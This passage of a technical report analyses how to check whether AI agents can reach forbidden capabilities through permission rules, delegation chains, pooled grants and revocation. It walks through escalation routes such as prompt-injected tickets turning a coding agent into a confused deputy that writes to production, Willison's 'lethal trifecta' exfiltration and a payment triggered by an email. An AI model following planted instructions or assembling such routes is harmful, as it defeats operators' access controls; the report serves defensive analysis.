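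The guessing machine for graphs fails here because it does not record the path it has taken. To confirm that an agent can get *v* from *a* and *b*, it has to confirm *a*, save that result, and then confirm *b*. If both come from an earlier permission that also needed two inputs, the machine must confirm that earlier permission twice. With 30 such layers, it would confirm the first one more than a billion times, while the counter program would make only 120 subtractions.

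Because the check is P-complete, using many processors is also unlikely to speed it up dramatically in the worst case. The table method for graphs covered 10,000 permissions in 14 rounds, but no comparable method exists for conjunctive rules unless every problem in P has one.

The check stays in NL if only O(log *n*) of the rules are conjunctive, because a guessing machine has enough memory for one bit per conjunctive rule to mark whether the agent has used it. The machine guesses an unmarked conjunctive rule and confirms its inputs one at a time by following a path of single-input rules from a starting permission or from the output of a marked rule. Then it marks the new rule. When it has marked enough rules, it looks for a path to the forbidden permission in the same way. For 10,000 permissions and 14 conjunctive rules, the marks take 14 bits.

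### Approvals from several people

Many companies require approval from more than one manager, such as any two of five. Expressing this as ordinary conjunctive rules takes one rule for each pair of managers, or 10 in all. Requiring any 10 of 20 managers to approve would take 184,756 rules.

The counter program needs only one rule for each such requirement, and its running time stays linear. The operator sets that rule's counter to the number of approvals required instead of the number of possible approvers, and the rule applies when the counter reaches zero. If the software accepts only ordinary rules, the operator can add permissions that mean "at least *j* approvals from the first *i* people". An agent gets this permission if it has at least *j* approvals from the first *i* − 1 people, or if it has at least *j* − 1 from them and person *i* approves. Requiring ten approvals from 20 people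 then takes at most 400 rules.

Thresholds of this kind are monotone, because an extra approval never turns "at least ten" from true to false. Spera is therefore mistaken in listing them as non-monotone conditions that such rules cannot express. "Exactly ten" would be outside the model, because an eleventh approval would make it false.

The check can also reveal that approvals are not independent. If the password to a shared mailbox gives access to two managers' accounts, the operator adds a rule from that password to each manager's approval. An agent that obtains the password can then meet a two-person requirement on its own, so the closure includes whatever the approvals protect.

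### Two safe agents can be unsafe together

Checking each agent separately is not enough if agents can pool their permissions. Spera proves this with three permissions, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give the forbidden permission *f*. An agent that holds only *u*₁ is safe because it can obtain nothing more, and so is an agent that holds only *u*₂, but the two agents together can obtain *f*.

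In a permission graph, two agents that are safe separately remain safe together. Every path starts at a single permission, which belongs to one agent or the other, so cl(*A* ∪ *B*) = cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*). Two safe agents can reach a forbidden capability together only if there is a conjunctive rule.

The company might try to protect its database by splitting the coding agent in two, with one agent reading tickets and the other reading the repository. The ticket reader can't obtain anything new. The repository reader can reach the build logs, the deployment role and the staging database, but it can't get an approval without a ticket. But if the ticket reader can send it the text of one open ticket, the two can write to production. The operator therefore has to run the check on the combined permissions of all agents that can pass things to one another.

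The theorem also describes how two-person controls are supposed to work. A bank requires two keys for its vault so that neither keyholder can open it alone, and this protects the vault only while the keyholders remain independent.

*From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) applies the theorem to a telecoms company's customer-service agents, with 12 capabilities and six rules. Two of the capabilities are forbidden. One is changing a payment method or amount, which none of the rules leads to, and the other is exporting account data in bulk. The paper describes its billing, service and payment agents as safe separately, but under its own rules each can reach bulk export alone. All three can classify a customer's intent and look up the customer's record. Classifying intent gives access to billing data, and combining it with the record lookup gives access to payment data.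 An agent with access to both kinds of data can export account data in bulk.

The same rules do contain a real example. An agent that can only classify intent is safe, and so is one that can only look up customers, but the two together can export the data. The author got three closures wrong with only six rules, which is a good reason to compute closures with a program.

### How common joint requirements are

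Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 multi-tool agent trajectories (records of the steps taken in a task) from two public benchmarks contain at least one conjunctive dependency (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% among the 500 trajectories from ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use web services, and 36.5% among the 400 from TaskBench, which breaks tasks into tool calls and records how they depend on one another.

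For ToolBench, a program inferred the labels, marking a dependency as conjunctive when a step appeared to need several earlier capabilities and no chain of single-input steps could explain it. Two people also labelled a sample of 50 trajectories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The TaskBench labels came from the dependency graphs supplied with the benchmark.

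Spera planned to repeat the measurement on two more benchmarks, AgentBench and Gorilla's APIBench. AgentBench would be useful because its operating-system and database tasks have formally defined preconditions, against which one could measure the program's errors. Both results were still pending when the study appeared. Spera's papers are also inconsistent about the source of the 42.6%, which *Capability Safety as Datalog* attributes to sessions at the telecoms company.

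The figures support the claim that tasks with several tools often contain steps with joint requirements, but they are weak evidence about how often a step needs several permissions. A step that combines a weather forecast with a calendar entry needs two pieces of data, but there may be no access rule that requires both. An operator would have to count the rules in their own system that require several permissions at once.

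The study also compared ways of planning tool calls. In its asynchronous test, where tools finish at different times, a planner that ignored joint requirements started steps with some inputs missing in 38.2% of the conjunctive cases. A safety check with this fault would raise false alarms because it would treat steps as possible too early. The fault would not cause it to miss a real route to a forbidden capability.

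### Checking the framework's other theorems

The non-compositionality theorem is correct, and Aguilar Peláez's *Spectral* uses it as the basis of a system, written partly in the proof language Lean, for checking groups of agents. Several other theorems in Spera's framework fail when worked through by hand, and apparently nobody has published a correction.

One of them concerns minimal unsafe sets. A set of permissions is minimal unsafe if it leads to a forbidden permission but stops doing so when any one member is removed. The coding example has ten:

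- "write to the production database" on its own;
- "approved change ticket" with any one of the repository, the token, the pipeline, the build logs or the deployment role;
- "read tickets" with any one of the repository, the token, the pipeline or the build logs.

A program can check in polynomial time whether a set *B* is minimal unsafe. It computes the closure of *B*, and then the closure of *B* without each of its members in turn. The set is minimal unsafe if the first closure contains a forbidden permission and none of the others do. This takes at most *n* + 1 closure computations, each in linear time. Spera states that the problem is coNP-complete, meaning as hard as confirming that an arbitrary logical formula has no satisfying assignment, but that could be true only if P = NP.

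An algorithm can list all the minimal unsafe sets in time polynomial in the length of the list. For a single forbidden permission *f*, it starts the list with {*f*}. For each listed set *K* and each rule (*S*, *v*) whose output *v* is in *K*, it replaces *v* with the inputs *S*. The resulting set is also unsafe. If that set contains no set already on the list, the algorithm removes any members not needed to keep it unsafe and adds the remaining set to the list.

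When this yields nothing new, the list is complete. Suppose instead that some unsafe set contains no listed set, and let *Y* be a largest such set. Since *Y* is unsafe but does not contain *f*, some rule (*S*, *v*) has all its inputs in *Y* and its output outside. Because *Y* is as large as possible, adding *v* to it gives a set that contains a listed set *K*, and *K* must include *v*. Replacing *v* in *K* with *S* then gives an unsafe set inside *Y*. Since the procedure has finished, this set contains a listed set, which contradicts the choice of *Y*.

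The list of minimal unsafe sets can be enormous. If production needed 20 approvals and each could come from either of two accounts, there would be over a million such sets made up of accounts alone. Spera proposes computing the list in advance and comparing each new group of agents with it. Computing the closure of the group's combined permissions gives the same answer in linear time without a list.

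The framework's original presentation also claims, incorrectly, that closure gain is submodular. Closure gain is the number of new members that added permissions bring to the closure. If it were submodular, a permission would never add more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. In the three-permission example, *u*₁ and *u*₂ each add 1 member to an empty set, but *u*₂ adds 2 once *u*₁ is present, because the two together also give *f*.

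The framework uses this claim to guarantee that picking the most valuable permission at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. Suppose *u*₁ and *u*₂ together unlock 1,000 other permissions but neither unlocks any alone, while *x* and *y* each unlock one. With two picks, the step-by-step method chooses *x* and *y* and gains 4 permissions, while the best pair, *u*₁ and *u*₂, gains 1,002.

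An emergent capability is one that an agent can obtain, but not through single-input rules alone. Deciding whether an agent has any is in NL, although the original presentation calls the problem P-complete. It is enough to look for one conjunctive rule whose inputs are all reachable by single-input rules and whose output is not. If the agent has any emergent capabilities, the rule that gives the first one has this form. For the coding agent, it is the rule for the approved change ticket. A nondeterministic machine can guess the rule, confirm each input by following a path, and confirm by inductive counting that no path leads to the output.

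The published proof also starts from the circuit problem, but any AND gate with two true inputs can produce an emergent capability, even when the circuit's output is false. *Capability Safety as Datalog* correctly states that checking the safety of a given set of permissions is P-complete, but presents this result as matching the faulty theorem.

The original presentation also includes a "first-step lemma", the claim that every permission an agent could safely add is the only missing input of some rule. This fails when a harmless permission *g* requires both *u*₁ and *u*₂ and the agent has neither. Adding *u*₁ is safe, but the rule for *g* is also missing *u*₂. An auditor who used the lemma to list an agent's possible next permissions would overlook *u*₁ and therefore the route to *g*.

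### Forbidden combinations

Sometimes each permission is acceptable on its own and only the combination is dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally in one agent. If an agent has all three, an attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data.

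Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. The limit applies until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three properties, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The list is similar to Willison's, but its third property is broader because it also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything out.

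As in a permission graph, a program can check separately whether each permission in a forbidden combination is in the closure, because the agent can collect the permissions one after another. This works in any monotone system, where an agent never loses a permission and no rule requires a permission to be absent. It doesn't work when permissions can expire or run out.

The operator should apply the limit to the closure as well as to the permissions they grant. The coding agent starts with two of Meta's properties, because it reads tickets that users write and has access to private source code. It has no permission to change anything or communicate. But its closure includes running arbitrary commands in the pipeline, and those commands can do both, so the agent can obtain all three properties.

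Meta's exception for supervised agents fits the same model, with the person's approval as an extra input to the risky step. Unlike the company's automatic change tickets, the approval must be something the agent can't obtain by itself. The single-session limit is harder to apply. If an agent can save a token in a file and read it in the next session, the operator has to check the two sessions together.

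*Unsafe Only in Combination*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses weighted hyperarcs to represent how risky a combination is. The weights let an operator treat some combinations as worse than others, whereas a closure gives only a yes or no. The paper's system, CAPSPLIT-IB, examines tool calls and makes the smallest change that removes an unsafe combination. In tests on three collections of attacks against agents, it reduced the attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%.

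### The smallest addition that makes a system unsafe

An operator whose agent passes the check may want to know how large the safety margin is. One measure is the smallest number of additional permissions, excluding *f* itself, that would let the agent reach *f*. In a permission graph, this number is always one if any addition works, because every path starts at a single permission. With conjunctive rules, finding the smallest number is NP-hard.

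The proof uses the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every item. It creates a permission for each set and each item, adds a rule from each set to every item it contains, and adds one conjunctive rule in which all the items together give *f*. Adding an item directly is never better than adding a set that contains it, so the smallest addition that makes *f* reachable is the same size as the smallest cover. The proof needs only one conjunctive rule, so the margin can be hard to compute even when the safety check is in NL.

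A quick estimate of how many accounts an attacker needs can be too high, which can make the system look safer than it is. Suppose writing to production needs six sign-offs. One account can give sign-offs 1, 2, 3 and 4, another can give 1, 3 and 5, and a third can give 2, 4 and 6. If we estimate by repeatedly choosing the account that can give the most sign-offs still missing, we start with the first account and end up needing all three. An attacker needs only the second and third.

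A minimal addition, meaning one with no unnecessary permissions, is much easier to find than the smallest one. The operator can start with all the permissions that someone might grant and remove them one at a time, putting one back only if *f* becomes unreachable without it. The result is minimal, but a different addition may be smaller.

Spera considers an attacker who adds rules instead of permissions and states that the problem is NP-hard for any budget of two or more additions. This is incorrect for a fixed budget, because a program can try every pair from a given list of possible rules in polynomial time. The problem becomes hard when the budget can grow with the system. For small margins, trying every combination is often practical. With 300 grantable permissions, there are 44,850 pairs and 4,455,100 triples, and checking each one takes a single closure computation.

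## Delegation and borrowed credentials: scopes, conditions and depth limits

So far, this report has assumed that an agent either has a permission or lacks it. In practice, an agent often works with limited authority borrowed from someone else. That authority may cover only some actions, apply only under some conditions, expire at a certain time, or come with a ban on passing it on.

### How authority reaches an agent

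Agents that act for a person often use OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access your calendar. The person approves a list of scopes, such as reading files or sending mail, and an authorization server issues an access token for those scopes. Scopes are coarse. For example, Surapani and colleagues note that a scope for reading files doesn't record which documents the task needs or when the task ends.

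*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the standard procedure for a service to trade a token it receives for another one. Under impersonation, the next service cannot distinguish the service that made the exchange from the user. Under delegation, the new token identifies both. The new token may be narrower than the old one, but the standard does not require this. The old token normally stays valid, so an exchange adds to what the agent can use. A request that lists two scopes and three target services is a request for both scopes at all three.

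In cloud accounts, administrators attach permissions to a role and list who may assume it. Anyone who assumes the role receives temporary credentials, which may allow them to assume another role. Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms*, give the example of a developer who should see only development storage but can use their role to assume a power-user role and reach a production database.

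An agent can also hand part of its authority to a sub-agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes this from splitting up a task, because delegation also passes on authority and responsibility. The check deals only with the authority. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each delegation token records the giver, the receiver, the permitted actions, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the parent token, so an auditor can trace the chain back to a human. OAuth has no agreed format for such chains, and *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one.

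### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988 with the example of a compiler that could write to a system directory, which held its usage statistics and also the billing records. A user who had no access to the billing records asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. The compiler was allowed to write to the directory and the user was allowed to name an output file, but nothing checked whether the user was allowed to write to that particular file.

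The company's pipeline is the same kind of deputy, and the permission graph already shows this with the edge from "run the pipeline" to "deployment role". In general, an operator should draw an edge from the permission to send a deputy requests to every permission the deputy will use for the sender.

The agent can be a deputy too, because a customer can put instructions in a ticket and the agent may follow them. A check that starts from the agent needs no change, since it already covers the worst choices the agent could make. A check that starts from the customer needs an extra edge from "file a ticket" to everything the agent holds. With that edge, the customer in the original example can reach the production database in five steps.

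With several agents, the deputy may receive the attacker's request through another agent. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The agent passes it to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, with no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

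Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) addresses part of the problem. An MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it, and it must call other services with a separate token instead of forwarding the client's. In the graph, these rules remove the edges from a token to services it was not issued for. They leave the edge from "call the server" to whatever the server's own token allows, so a server with a broad token can still act as a deputy.

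### Adding labels to the graph

Suppose the company removes the saved token from its repository and passes the deployment role between agents instead. The release agent holds the role for both the staging and the production database. The operator allows five hand-overs.

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Release agent | Test agent | The role, for staging only |
| Test agent | Coding agent | Whatever the test agent received |
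| Release agent | Planning agent | The role, for both databases |
| Planning agent | Review agent | Whatever the planning agent received |
| Review agent | Coding agent | Whatever the review agent received |

A plain graph has an edge from the release agent's role to the production database, and a path from that role to the coding agent's. The graph therefore implies that the coding agent can write to production. Whether it can depends on how many times the agents may pass the release agent's role on, which the graph doesn't include.

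The remedy, known as a product construction, copies each node once for every possible label. Each node is now a triple of a permission (such as "deployment role held by the test agent"), a scope, and a remaining depth, which is the number of further hand-overs the grant allows. A delegation from *X* to *Y* becomes an edge from (*X*, *S*, *d*) to (*Y*, *S*′, *d* − 1) for every *d* ≥ 1, where *S*′ is what remains of the scope *S*. Only the copies whose scope includes production have an edge to the production database.

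With a limit of three hand-overs, the search finds the following:

| Hand-overs | Through the test agent | Through the planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release agent: both databases, 3 left | Release agent: both databases, 3 left |
| 1 | Test agent: staging, 2 left | Planning agent: both databases, 2 left |
| 2 | Coding agent: staging, 1 left | Review agent: both databases, 1 left |
| 3 | None | Coding agent: both databases, 0 left |

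The coding agent can write to production. If the operator lowers the depth limit to two, the longer route stops at the review agent, and the coding agent has access only to staging.

The labels also prevent a more dangerous mistake, wrongly reporting that production is safe. With a limit of three, the role reaches the coding agent twice. A program that recorded only whether the coding agent has the role would store the staging version first and skip the second arrival as already found.

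For *n* permissions, *s* scopes and a depth limit of *K*, the product has *n* · *s* · (*K* + 1) nodes, which is 40 in the example. For 10,000 permissions, 20 scopes and a limit of five, it has 1.2 million, which an ordinary search handles easily. A guessing machine needs 21 bits to store one of those nodes. It can compute from the delegation rules whether an edge joins two labelled nodes, so it doesn't need the whole product written out. The check therefore stays in NL as long as the number of labels is polynomial in the size of the input.

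The program can reduce any depth limit above *n* · *s* − 1 to that number, because a limit that large has the same effect as no limit. A shortest path never visits the same permission with the same scope twice, since cutting out the loop would leave more depth to spare. Without this reduction, a limit of a billion, which takes only 30 bits to write down, would multiply the size of the graph by a billion.

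Depth limits can also differ between delegations. *AGENTCAP* (2026) requires a rule for each delegating pair of agent types, and each rule has its own maximum depth. The same labels can represent these limits. But a depth limit restricts only the length of a chain. If every agent can delegate to ten others, a limit of three still allows 1,110 delegates.

### Conditions and expiry times

Some conditions have a fixed answer, such as whether the agent runs in a European data centre. The operator can delete the edges whose conditions fail and search the remaining ones.

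Expiry times are only slightly harder to check, because only the time varies. If *m* delegations each have a start and an end, the set of valid delegations changes at most 2*m* times. One search for each period between changes is enough to find any chain whose delegations are all valid at the same time.

When many conditions vary independently, deciding whether some set of circumstances opens a complete path is NP-complete. For example, the formula "(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *z*)" can be represented as a chain of two steps. The first step has two parallel delegations, one valid when *x* is true and the other when *y* is true. The second also has two, one valid when *x* is false and the other when *z* is true. A choice of *x*, *y* and *z* opens a path through both steps exactly when it makes the formula true. Longer formulas give longer chains, so a fast method for conditional delegations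 would also solve satisfiability quickly.

An operator can avoid this difficulty by keeping every edge whose condition could ever hold and ignoring conflicts between conditions. This over-approximation may raise false alarms, but it doesn't miss real routes. It also catches an agent that reads a password under a night-time delegation and uses it in the morning, which a search for chains valid at a single moment would miss.

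### Scopes that can be any set

The product stays small only if there are few scopes. If a scope can be any subset of *m* resources, each permission needs 2ᵐ copies.

The program often does not need those copies. If delegations can only remove resources, access to the production database lasts through a chain exactly when every delegation in the chain passes it on. For each forbidden resource, the program can delete the delegations that drop it and run one search over the rest.

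This shortcut fails when a later delegation requires a right that an earlier one may have removed. Suppose the review agent accepts only grants that include access to the review queue. The program then has to track which other rights each route preserved, and the problem is NP-complete even though scopes only shrink. The proof uses the same chain of steps as before. The grant starts with two rights for each variable, "*x*" and "not *x*". A delegation that stands for *x* requires the first right and removes the second, so no route can rely on both. The problem is in NP because a scope can shrink at most *m* times, which keeps the shortest dangerous chain short enough to check.

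If a token service can both add and remove rights, the check can become PSPACE-complete, as with the earlier rules that granted and revoked permissions.

For shrinking scopes, the operator can use a polynomial-time approximation. The operator treats "agent *X* has right *r*" as a separate permission for each pair, as if agents could combine rights from all the grants they receive. A hand-over that requires certain rights becomes a set of conjunctive rules, and computing the closure gives the answer. This check misses nothing, because whoever holds a grant also holds each right in it. It raises a false alarm when an agent has all the required rights but never in a single grant.

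### Names that refer to other names

Some systems delegate to a name instead of a particular party. In SPKI/SDSI, a certificate framework from the 1990s, every key holder can define names, and the definitions can use names that others have defined. The company could grant the deployment role to "the release team's leads' assistants". To find out who they are, a program looks up the release team's leads and then each lead's assistants. The words it has yet to look up form a stack, a list from which it always takes the top item.

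The stack can grow without limit. If everyone's "helpers" include their helpers' helpers, the program can keep expanding the name to helpers' helpers' helpers and so on. Using the stack's contents as a label would therefore give an infinite graph.

Somesh Jha and Thomas Reps showed in 2002 that questions about these certificates are reachability questions about pushdown systems (finite machines with a stack), and that known algorithms answer them in polynomial time. A program can answer them without storing the stack by collecting facts such as "Ann's helpers include Bob". If Bob's helpers include Cara, the definition above makes Cara one of Ann's helpers too.

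Each step combines two facts to get a third, which is a conjunctive rule, so the whole calculation is a closure. With 1,000 key holders and ten names each, there are at most 10 million facts to find. Reachability in pushdown systems is P-complete, so the check is probably not in NL once names can be linked. SPKI controls onward delegation with a yes-or-no flag instead of a count, so this control needs only two labels and adds little to the calculation.

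### What attenuation guarantees

Wei and Xiong define a grant as no broader than its parent if it permits only effects that the parent permits, keeps all the parent's obligations and constraints, and is valid only when the parent is. If each grant in a chain is no broader than the one before, none can be broader than the root grant. An operator can therefore bound everything passed down the chain by examining the root grant, however many agents join later.

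In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a scope lists permitted resources, actions and classes of data. At each delegation, software outside the model keeps only the entries that also appear in the receiving role's lists. Delegation can add entries to a fourth list, of actions that the agent must not combine, but cannot remove them.

*AGENTCAP* treats a request for wider authority as malformed. Each time it verifies a chain, it works back from the last token to the root and rechecks every signature and every narrowing of authority. Such checks can be fast. Wei and Xiong cite a report that measured about 0.22 milliseconds per hand-over in cA2A, a system for delegation between agents. At that rate, a chain of ten hand-overs would take roughly two milliseconds.

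The guarantee holds only if every service enforces the grant it receives. Muruaga points out that token exchange can record who passed authority to whom without narrowing that authority. Tallam (2026) reports a failure on a production platform, with no attacker involved, in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. A gateway was supposed to tie each session to one workspace. When it failed to do so, it fell back to a global login, and later requests reached resources outside the workspace. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail instead. A check based on the intended delegations would have missed this access because its graph would have had no edge for the fallback.

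Attenuation also doesn't limit what an agent learns by using its grant. In the original example, the sub-agent's grant is properly narrowed to read-only access to the repository, but the sub-agent can still find the pipeline token in a configuration file, and that token starts a new chain with its own root.

### Two narrow grants can add up

The guarantee applies to one chain at a time, but an agent can receive grants from several. Suppose again that writing to the production database requires both the deployment role and an approved change ticket. The release agent passes the role to the coding agent, and a support agent passes it a ticket. The coding agent now holds both and can write to production, even though neither of the other agents could and neither passed on more than it had.

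The operator therefore has to start the check from all the root grants together, as with agents that can pool their permissions. Spending limits also add up, as they did for the two agents that were each allowed one purchase.

A single client can also accumulate grants. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that in the July 2026 version of MCP, a client that needs more access mid-task should keep the scopes it requested earlier. An agent that first asks to read mail and later to send it may therefore end up with both permissions. A check before the run should include every scope that the user or the authorization server might approve during it.

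Muruaga handles combinations by comparing each action with what the agents have already done in the session. For example, an agent that has read a confidential document may no longer send mail outside the company. Muruaga's proof assumes that the operator has listed every dangerous combination and that an attacker cannot work across sessions. Computing the closure in advance can help an operator find combinations to list.

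### Six kinds of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add agents to relationship-based access control, which stores relationships such as "Alice may view this folder" in a graph and decides access requests by following those relationships. They distinguish six kinds of delegation, which affect the reachability check as follows.

| Kind | Limit on the agent | Effect on the check |
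|---|---|---|
| Full | None beyond the delegator's own limits | A plain edge |
| Scoped | Certain actions or resources | A scope label; stays in NL if scopes are few |
| Conditional | Only while a condition holds | Stays in NL if the conditions are fixed; NP-complete if many vary independently |
| Temporal | Only within a time window | One graph search for each period |
| Depth-bounded | At most *K* further hand-overs | A depth label; stays in NL |
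| Group | Several principals must approve | A conjunctive rule; P-complete in general |

They encode a small depth limit with a separate copy of the delegation relation for each level from 0 to *K*, which is the depth part of the product construction. Group approval does not fit into their graph language because the language has no general way to count, so a trusted component checks the approvals before adding the delegation to the graph.

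For an agent to view a folder, a chain of delegations must lead to the agent from a human who may view the folder, and the agent must have an active session in the right part of the organisation. This conjunction does not take the check out of NL, because being able to view a folder never helps an agent meet either requirement. A program can therefore answer two separate path questions and combine the results once at the end.

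Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their system admits an agent, there is a human with the same permission, a valid delegation chain from that human and an active session. The theorem covers access only under the delegations that exist at the time, so an operator would still have to work out from the delegation rules what the agent could reach after further delegations.

The access checks are fast. On a graph of about 786,000 relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. With the agents, the mean check took 2.2 times as long as without them, because a minority of checks were much slower.

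### Denials, boundaries and roles in the cloud

Cloud policies contain features that a simple graph edge does not show. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, a request needs a policy that allows it, and an explicit denial in any applicable policy overrides every permission. If an identity has a permission boundary, its own policies can grant only the actions that the boundary also allows.

None of this complicates the search if the policies are fixed, because a program evaluates them first and draws an edge only where the final result is "allowed".

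The check is harder when an agent's own steps can remove permissions as well as add them. Joining a group, for example, might give the agent access to staging but deny it access to production, so the system would no longer be monotone. An operator can keep the check conservative by ignoring any denial that the agent might pick up later. If the agent can delete an existing denial, the graph needs an edge from the permission to edit policies to whatever the denial blocks.

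Assuming a role also changes which policies apply. The temporary credentials have the role's permissions instead of the user's, but an agent that still has its old credentials can switch between the two. The nodes should therefore stand for permissions under a particular credential. Otherwise a denial attached to one role would seem to block access that the agent still has through another.

Some escalations need two permissions at once. Sitharaman and colleagues mention an AWS user who is allowed to start virtual machines and pass a role to them. The user can start a machine under a more powerful role and run commands there. This escalation follows a conjunctive rule, and the new machine acts as a deputy.

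Their study uses a hypergraph to analyse privileges across cloud providers. Its nodes are users, roles and other user attributes, resources and their attributes, permissions, and policy classes. One kind of hyperedge assigns a user to a role. Another links a role, a resource type and a policy class, and is labelled with the permitted operations. The team tested the method on artificial policies modelled on AWS, with 200 to 4,000 users. With 4,000 users, detecting privilege problems took 0.12 seconds with the hypergraph, 0.45 seconds with a standard policy graph and 1.2 seconds with a graph built from attributes.

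These times do not establish the paper's claim that detection takes O(*n* log *n*) time. According to the paper, the hypergraph has about *n*^1.5 hyperedges and takes O(*n*²) time to build, so the claim leaves out construction. The paper only sketches its proofs. The hypergraph method took 0.3 seconds for 250 users in the case study, longer than for 4,000 users in the simulation, and the paper does not explain the difference.

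A more serious flaw for safety is that a check using the model's permission formula could miss real access. The formula intersects the labels of all the hyperedges that contain both the user and the resource. If one hyperedge allowed only reading and another allowed only writing, the formula would give the user neither permission. In a cloud account, separate grants add up, so the user would have both.

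Despite its name, the hypergraph does not capture joint requirements either. A path can enter a hyperedge through any one of its members, so each step needs only one permission, as in an ordinary graph. To catch a user who can both start a machine and pass it a role, an operator would have to add a rule that requires both permissions. The model does not represent explicit denials or permission boundaries separately, so a program would have to evaluate those before building the hypergraph.

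## Revocation, single-use tokens, budgets and order

In most of the examples so far, an agent that obtained a permission kept it. But some credentials expire or work only once, budgets run down, and administrators revoke roles. In these cases, the closure no longer gives an exact answer.

Suppose writing to the production database still requires the deployment role and an approved change ticket. The company removes the earlier loopholes and gives the coding agent one single-use voucher per task. The agent can exchange the voucher for the role or for a ticket, so it never has both. But the closure contains both, and therefore also contains write access to production.

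The order of steps can matter too. Suppose the company removes the voucher and lets the agent request the role and the ticket freely, except that the ticket service refuses anyone who currently has the role. To write to production, the agent must then get the ticket before the role. If agents can also give up the role, an agent that requested the role first can drop it, get a ticket and request the role again. Losing a permission can therefore bring an agent closer to a forbidden capability.

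A program can no longer consider permissions one by one, because the steps possible next depend on everything the agent holds and lacks at that moment.

### The same problem in automated planning

Researchers in automated planning have studied this problem since the 1970s. A planner receives a list of initially true facts and a list of actions. Each action has conditions and makes some facts true and others false. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In this setting, the facts are permissions, the actions are rules, and the goal is the forbidden capability *F*. The operator hopes that no plan exists.

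In 1994 Tom Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. It is NP-complete if actions may require a fact to be false but never make one false. If actions only add facts and only require facts to be true, it can be decided in polynomial time by computing the closure.

The problem is NP-complete when an agent never loses permissions but may need to lack one permission to gain another. The agent gains each permission at most once, so with *n* permissions a dangerous sequence has at most *n* steps, and a program can verify it quickly. Finding such a sequence can be as hard as satisfiability, as with shrinking scopes. For each variable, the agent can take the permission "*x*" only if it lacks "not *x*", and vice versa, so it can choose only one value. It gets *F* only if its choices make the formula true.

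Forced losses make the problem PSPACE-complete even if no rule requires a permission to be absent. The system can include a second permission, "no *x*", which the agent loses whenever it gains *x* and regains whenever it loses *x*. Requiring "no *x*" then has the same effect as requiring *x* to be absent.

### Roles that administrators assign and revoke

In role-based access control, administrators give permissions to roles and roles to users. Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues (2006), in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, connected the analysis of such systems with planning. Partly through this connection, they proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a group of administrators can eventually give a user a particular role. They also studied whether the group can take a role away, which matters for an AI agent if the role belongs to the person who can switch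 the agent off.

*Toward Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2008) examines which features cause the difficulty. In its model, an assignment rule states which administrators may give a role and which roles a user must have or lack to receive it. A revocation rule states who may take a role away. The system can also declare roles mutually exclusive.

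In one example, a bank allows nobody to be both a cashier and a loan officer. Carl, a cashier, can become a loan officer if three administrators cooperate. Andy removes him as cashier, Alice makes him an ordinary employee and Adam makes him a loan officer. The analyst can also mark some administrators as trusted, and the check then assumes they will do nothing. If Adam is trusted, Bob, a loan officer, can never become a cashier, because only Adam can remove Bob from his current role. An operator could use the same method to find out which administrators, human or AI, a "safe" verdict depends on trusting.

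Mutually exclusive roles affect complexity in the same way as rules that require a role to be absent. To make cashier and loan officer exclusive, one can add "not a loan officer" to every rule that assigns cashiers, and "not a cashier" to every rule that assigns loan officers. The table therefore treats the two features as one.

| Can rules require an absence? | Can permissions be lost? | Planning | Roles, from Jha and colleagues |
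|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Yes | No | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| No | Yes | PSPACE-complete | Linear time |
| No | No | Linear time | Linear time |

The results differ only in the third row. In planning, an action can remove a fact as a side effect, just as exchanging the voucher uses it up. In the role model, revocation is a separate step that nobody has to take. If no rule requires an agent to lack a role, losing one never helps the agent, so the worst case is that nobody revokes anything. An operator can therefore let administrators revoke permissions and still have a fast check, as long as gaining one permission never removes another and no rule requires a permission to be absent.

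Jha and colleagues found one more easy case, in which assignment rules have no conditions on the user's current roles. To solve it, a program removes as many of the user's roles as it can and checks whether some rule can assign the target role without breaking an exclusion. They noted that the Oracle database's role system fit this case.

They also tested two existing tools, NuSMV and XSB, on two examples written by hand and five generated at random. NuSMV is a model checker, a program that explores the states of a system to see whether a property always holds. XSB is a logic programming system that derives new facts from rules. Before running either tool, they removed rules that could never apply or could not affect the target role.

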